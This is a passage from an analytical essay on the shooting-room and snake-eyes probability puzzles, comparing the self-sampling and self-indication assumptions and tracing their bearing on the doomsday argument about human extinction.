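McCutcheon attributes all these difficulties to the infinite average number of players. To test this explanation, *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* introduces the Brutal Room, where the groups are the same size but the odds are reversed. Players win only on double six, so each group that plays loses with probability 35/36, and most games end after the first roll. The average number of players is 35/26, or about 1.35.

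McCutcheon avoids the problem of drawing from an infinite pool by imagining that the game repeats through an infinite past and future and that everyone plays exactly once. A player then has a 26/35 chance of being in the first group, 13/70 of being in the second, and 13/252 of being in the third. The chances for all the groups add up to 1.

While betting, the player gives winning a probability of 1/36. With probability 13/18, the player is alone at the debriefing and must have lost. Otherwise others are present, and the player's chance of having won is 1/10. The weighted average of these estimates is 5/18 × 1/10, which is 1/36, so the player does not expect the estimate to rise or fall on average.

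The same method fails in the shooting room. If the first group has a weight of 1, the second has a weight of 8.75, the third has a weight of about 85, and the weights keep growing, so they cannot be scaled to add up to 1. In general, a player's chance of being in the first group is 1 divided by the average number of players, so it cannot be an ordinary positive number when that average is infinite. With tenfold growth, the average is infinite whenever a group's chance of surviving is at least 1/10.

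McCutcheon therefore groups the shooting room with the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin-tossing game has an infinite average prize, and doubts that either has a fully satisfying solution. This explains where the conflict comes from but leaves open what George should believe.

But the Brutal Room does count against averaging over games. A player there loses with probability 35/36, or about 0.972, but the share of players who lose, averaged over games, is 0.997. Team NO's method therefore gives a different answer from the player's risk even when nothing is infinite.

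### Whether to press the button

In one variant of the game, each player can press a button that kills them with probability 1/2 and otherwise guarantees their survival, whatever the dice show. In George's room, the chance of dying without pressing it is 1/36 by the one-roll argument, which favours leaving the button alone, and 9/10 by the frequency argument, which favours pressing it.

Suppose first that the pool is finite, with enough people for 300 groups, and a mayor advises all the players. A mayor who wants to save lives should tell them not to press, because pressing causes 18 times as many deaths on average. After 99.98 percent of games, however, pressing looks like the better advice, since at least nine tenths of the players die if nobody presses and about half die if everyone does. The average favors not pressing because nearly all the players are in the rare games without a double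 six.

With an infinite pool, the average number of deaths is infinite whether or not everyone presses, so the mayor can no longer use it to choose. Each player is safer not pressing, whatever the round. Yet in every game that ends, fewer people are expected to die if everyone presses. Both statements follow from the rules without any assumption about George's place in the queue, so the conflict remains even if we refuse to give that place a probability.

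The timing of the offer matters too. A comment on *Snake Eyes Paradox* points out that the puzzle doesn't specify when the losers die. Each player might receive a box that contains either money or snakes and opens a year later. The organiser could then wait until the game was over, gather the players, and offer them the button. There are finitely many players, and at least nine tenths of their boxes contain snakes. If everyone presses, about half of them die. After a long enough game, players who shared a countably additive prior would all refuse, because each would think they had probably been near the front of the queue, and at least nine tenths of them would die.

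This is Tracy's argument at its strongest, and George can anticipate it while he is still in the shooting room. He should refuse the button before his roll and accept it at the debriefing. With a finite pool this plan is sensible, because the game will probably run out of people before a double six comes up, and then he will never need the second half. With an infinite pool, a double six comes up with probability one, so he can already foresee reversing his decision at the debriefing.

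## Random observers and the doomsday argument

Euclid and George belong to a pool of people who exist whether or not the organiser calls them. But people who are never born never exist, so applying the puzzle to human extinction requires a version in which the game itself creates the players.

### A game without a pool

The snakes in Martin Randall's *Snake Eyes Paradox* meet this need, because the deity creates each batch, twice the size of the last, just before rolling the dice for it. If the roll is snake eyes, the batch gets red eyes and the game ends. Otherwise, the batch gets blue eyes and the deity creates the next one. A new snake has no eyes yet and doesn't know which batch it is in. It wants to know the chance that its eyes will be red.

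Nobody drew the snake from a pool, so it needs another way to weigh the possible games. Randall tried two, one of which was the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, each game length keeps the probability that the dice give it, and the snake is equally likely to be any of the snakes in that game. This calculation is the same as Team NO's average over games, so the chance of red eyes is about 0.52.

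The self-indication assumption (SIA) also weights each game length by its number of snakes, so a game of n batches has the weight p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹(2ⁿ − 1). The first three weights are about 0.03, 0.08 and 0.18, and each later one is about twice the one before. Probabilities have to add up to 1, but these weights add up to infinity, so SIA does not directly define a chance of red eyes.

Randall then gave the deity a limited supply of souls. If the last possible batch survives its roll, its snakes get purple eyes. The total weight is now finite and the calculation is the same as for the truncated game, so SIA gives exactly 1/36 for red eyes. As the supply of souls grows, the chance of purple eyes approaches 17/36 and the chance of blue eyes approaches 1/2. Randall tentatively put purple at 34/36, but that is the chance of being in a game that runs out of souls, and about half the snakes in such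 a game have blue eyes. Under SSA, the chance of purple eyes instead approaches zero, and the chance of red eyes stays near 0.52.

Randall's verdict on the Manifold market was based on this difference. According to the market's clarification about capping the game, the probability of a game without snake eyes goes to zero as the cap rises. Randall took this to presuppose SSA, but it doesn't, because the clarification was about the game as seen from outside, where the probability goes to zero under either assumption. Only a snake's own estimate behaves differently under SIA.

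### A snake that knows it is first

The two assumptions also disagree when no infinite total is involved. Suppose the deity tells a snake that it is the first one. Under SIA, a game with seven snakes starts with seven times the weight, but only one of the seven is first, which cancels the extra weight. The same happens for every game length, so only the dice probabilities remain, and the chance that the coming roll is snake eyes is 1/36.

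Under SSA, the games with more snakes get no extra weight to begin with, but they still lose weight when the snake learns that it is first. A snake in a one-batch game is certain to be first, while a snake in a three-batch game has only a 1/7 chance. Being first is therefore evidence that the game is short. The chance of snake eyes on the coming roll is

1 ÷ [1 + q/3 + q²/7 + q³/15 + …] ≈ 0.63,

where q is 35/36 as before. The deity has not yet rolled, and the snake knows that the dice are fair.

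| What the snake knows | Chance of red eyes under SSA | Chance of red eyes under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its batch | 52% | Not defined |
| It is in the first batch | 63% | 1/36 |
| It is in the second batch | 56% | 1/36 |
| It is in the third batch | 54% | 1/36 |
| It is in a very late batch | 51% | 1/36 |

SSA avoids the conflict that troubled Tracy, because the chance is above one half whether one sorts the snakes by batch or by length of game, but this requires giving up the one-roll argument in every batch. Randall says that a snake in an SSA world finds the past normal and the future surprising, while a snake in an SIA world finds that the deity has been rolling harmlessly for an unimaginably long time but that the next roll is ordinary.

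Randall thought that a snake could test the two assumptions by watching what happens. A commenter replied that if the deity is still answering questions, the dice have not been rolled yet, so the chance is 1/36. Repeating the game supports the commenter's answer, because in a million separate games about one first snake in 36 would get red eyes, and first snakes that bet at 63 percent would lose heavily. A defender of SSA has to argue that a single game is different.

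### Who belongs in the class

The philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes that answer to Leslie in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996). He objects that what matters is how many observers would exist whatever the outcome, not the number of repetitions. Suppose a universe already contains a thousand people, and a coin toss adds either ten more or one more. Someone who learns that the toss created them should think it about ten times as likely that it added ten people as that it added one. This holds even under SSA, because the new people make up about 1 percent of everyone if ten are added and about 0.1 percent if one is.

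The first snake's estimate is just as sensitive to bystanders. If the class includes a thousand other observers who exist whatever the dice do, the snake's chance of red eyes falls from 63 percent to about 12 percent. With a billion bystanders it is about 5 percent, and it approaches 1/36 as their number grows.

In the original puzzle, if the reference class includes everyone in a pool of fixed size, the number of observers is the same however the dice fall. Euclid's place in the queue therefore gives him no evidence about the dice, and SSA gives exactly 1/36, whether or not he knows his round. So SSA supports the frequency argument only when the reference class excludes people the organiser never calls.

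In Reeves and Ivanhoe's answers to Lorxus, Reeves considered dropping the pool and creating people as each group needed them. Reeves called this "a very different question" and thought it sidestepped the paradox, since everyone agrees that about half of the people ever created will die. The question does change under SSA, but under SIA the first person created faces a risk of 1/36 with or without a pool. The agreed figure of one half describes a finished game, and a newly created person waiting for the roll can still ask which figure to use.

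Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, traces such disagreements to a missing selection mechanism. Suppose a forest contains either a pack of five wolves or a pack of ten, and someone was going to show you a wolf in any case. Seeing it gives you no evidence about the size of the pack. If both packs live in the forest and you happen to spot one wolf, it is twice as likely to come from the larger pack. Burock argues that the same difficulty arises with balls in boxes, so being an observer doesn't resolve it. Euclid's case includes a selection mechanism, because an organiser draws him from a pool. The snake puzzle doesn't include one, and SSA and SIA are two ways of supplying one.

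### From snakes to people

The doomsday argument puts us in the position of a snake that knows its batch. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it first, and Leslie first set it out clearly in print in 1989. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, supposes that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that the evidence about wars, asteroids and so on makes the smaller total 5 percent likely. About 60 billion people have been born so far. Under SSA, a birth rank near 60 billion is a thousand times as likely if the total is 200 billion, because there are a thousand times fewer possible ranks. The odds on the smaller total therefore rise from 5:95 to 5,000:95, a probability of about 98 percent.

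The doomsday argument shifts whatever probability of extinction one starts with, so a person who was extremely confident of a long future may remain fairly confident. Leslie did not conclude that extinction is almost certain, and he hoped that people who accepted the shift would work harder to reduce the risks.

Leslie holds that a player in the shooting room may stop panicking only if the dice are unpredictable even in principle, which limits the argument. His reasoning seems to be that before an undetermined roll, the number of players isn't settled, so there is no fixed group for anyone to be a random member of. Our early birth rank should therefore worry us less if human survival depends on undetermined events, but the argument keeps its full force if the outcome is already settled, as the path of an asteroid might be. Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*,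 still held that such an argument may fail to support strong pessimism in a non-deterministic world.

Hanson called the appeal to non-determinism "just sloppy thinking", and there is a good case for this view. If someone rolled the dice last week and sealed the results in an envelope, a player who has not seen them knows no more than a player whose dice are still in the air. The first snake's figures, 63 percent under SSA and 1/36 under SIA, are also the same in both cases, because neither calculation uses the time of the roll or the laws behind it.

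Hanson thought the shooting room was a counterexample to the doomsday argument for another reason. Its players know the risk, whereas we do not know the risk of extinction. He therefore proposed a version in which the players do not know which rolls win. As in Finney's game, a winning roll brings a reward and ends the game. The winning rolls are equally likely to be double six alone or any double, so the chance of winning on each roll is either 1/36 or 1/6. Hanson guessed that players who could not see the size of their group should lean towards 1/36, and that players who could see it would get the bias Leslie expected. He invited the mailing list to work out the details.

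If the players come from a large pool, the first guess is right. The harder rule produces longer games, which call far more people, so being called is strong evidence for it. The second guess is only partly right. The first group plays under either rule, so players who see that they are in it lose that evidence and return to even odds between the rules, with a 7/72 chance of winning (about 10 percent). With each later group, the odds on the harder rule rise by a factor of 7/6. Seeing a small group therefore raises a player's estimated chance of winning, but never above 7/72. Eliezer Yudkowsky had offered 7/72 as the answer for every player, then accepted on the same list that a crowded room is evidence for the harder rule.

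### Whether existing is evidence

William Eckhardt, who devised the betting version, replied more directly to Leslie in 1997. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* quotes his argument that players should not regard themselves as random or typical until the game is over. Before that, a player has only about a 3 percent chance of belonging to the losing majority. By the same reasoning, people living now should not regard themselves as random members of a species whose history is unfinished.

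This keeps the player's probability at 1/36 without appealing to determinism. It is less convincing as a refutation of SSA, because it uses the 1/36 to show that the player is not random, and a defender of SSA disputes that figure for players who were not drawn from a larger pool. McCutcheon objects that Eckhardt seems to accept 0.9 after the game, which leads back to the problem at the debriefing. The doomsday argument also doesn't require a real lottery among humans. Bostrom describes the random sampling as only a metaphor in *The Doomsday Argument*, an annotated reading list from the Anthropic Preprint Archive.

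Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour*, concede more to Leslie. They agree that, given that we exist, our living now is evidence for an early end, but argue that our existing at all is evidence for a late one, because a longer history has room for more people. In simple cases the two effects cancel. In the example with 200 billion and 200 trillion people, our existence multiplies the odds of the larger total by a thousand and our living now divides them by a thousand, so the chance of the smaller total returns to 5 percent. Bostrom's reading list classes this as another use of SIA.

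A thought experiment in Bostrom's 1996 paper shows the cancellation with real people. An experimenter puts 303 sleeping volunteers into four buildings, with 100 in each of three buildings and three in the fourth, then picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it. A volunteer who wakes should be 99 percent confident of being in a full building, because 300 of the 303 volunteers are. The volunteer then learns that their room is on the second floor, which is occupied in every building. The right estimate is now 75 percent, the original chance that the experimenter would pick a full building. If the volunteer ignored the evidence of having woken up and used only the floor, the answer would be 8 percent.

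The sleepers play the same role as Euclid's pool. The doubtful step is treating people who might never have existed as if they were asleep in a building. SIA requires this step, and SIA has an awkward consequence that Bostrom calls the presumptuous philosopher. Suppose physicists have two equally well supported theories, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Under SIA, a philosopher could declare the larger universe almost certain and tell the physicists that an experiment is unnecessary.

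*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* seeks a position between the two by separating chance events from rival theories. Larger populations count in favour of one outcome of a chance event over another, but not in favour of one theory over another. The first snake knows the chance of snake eyes, so its estimate remains 1/36. We do not know the chance that a species like ours dies out early, so our birth rank can still be evidence about that chance.

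The size of the shift depends on how uncertain we are about that chance. Suppose again that the total is 200 billion or 200 trillion, this time with even odds. If we know the chance of early extinction for such a species is one half, our birth rank leaves the probability of an early end at one half. If we regard every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it rises to 86 percent. If we think either all such species die out early or none do, it rises to 99.9 percent, as in the usual doomsday calculation. In Hanson's game, the same method leads players in the first group to favour the rule with more winning rolls, which is what Hanson thought the doomsday argument implied.

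This account of the shooting room is better than Leslie's because it explains why knowing about the dice should calm the players, whether or not determinism is true. But it doesn't remove every strange result. In *Reasoning about doom*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a device that will destroy humanity if a certain unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure our survival for millions of years if it is odd. Given SSA and our early birth rank, we should be almost certain that the digit is even. Leslie can't appeal to indeterminism here, because the digit is already fixed. The digit is also the same for every species in the universe, so it counts as part of a theory rather than a chance event.

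### How far the comparison with extinction goes

Van Horn changed position on this question. In the July 2015 post, Van Horn declared "imminent extinction averted" now that the frequency argument was gone. After an email exchange with Aaronson, Van Horn wrote in the comments on *The Dice Room, Human Extinction, and Consistency of Bayesian Probability Theory* that the Dice Room was not an appropriate metaphor for extinction. The kidnapper takes victims from a larger population, which has no counterpart in human history.

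Van Horn then offered a separate model of extinction. Each generation is ten times as large as the last and has a 1/36 risk of being the final one, and "you" are a random member of all the humans who will ever live. If you know your generation, the probability that it is the last is about 9/10. This is the same effect that gave the first snake's 63 percent, but with faster growth. Van Horn called the numbers unrealistic. Treating "you" as a random member also assumes SSA, so the model illustrates what SSA implies but cannot independently support the doomsday argument.

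Unlike players in the shooting room, who do not know which round they are in, we also know our approximate birth rank. Knowing the round would remove the case for a high estimate of the chance of death, even for Tracy in Bartha and Hitchcock's infinitesimal model. The doomsday argument starts from a known rank, so the frequency argument cannot support its pessimistic conclusion. The doomsday argument needs SSA, with a reference class that excludes people who are never born.

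The frequency argument also works only if the groups keep growing until the end, because otherwise the last group is not most of the total. Human numbers could level off or shrink long before extinction. The doomsday argument depends less on growth, which makes the probability shift larger but does not cause it. If the deity creates only one snake per batch, red-eyed snakes make up about 10 percent of the snakes in an average game, instead of 52 percent. Yet under SSA the first snake's chance of red eyes is still 27 percent, almost ten times the chance of rolling snake eyes.

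We also know more about the human population than our own birth rank. Schwarz compares humanity to a colony of bacteria that has doubled every hour for days. Someone who knows only this should expect the colony to keep growing for a while. Humanity's past growth likewise favours a larger future total, though we also have reasons to think the growth will stop.

Schwarz also objects to comparing only two possible totals. Suppose that every total up to 10¹⁰⁰ people is initially equally likely. SSA then makes any particular small total more likely than any particular large one, but there are so many large totals that we are more than 99 percent likely to be in the first half of all humans. This optimistic result comes from the starting assumption, which puts nearly all the probability on huge populations. If each order of magnitude is equally likely instead, the chance that we are in the first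 half is about 50 percent.
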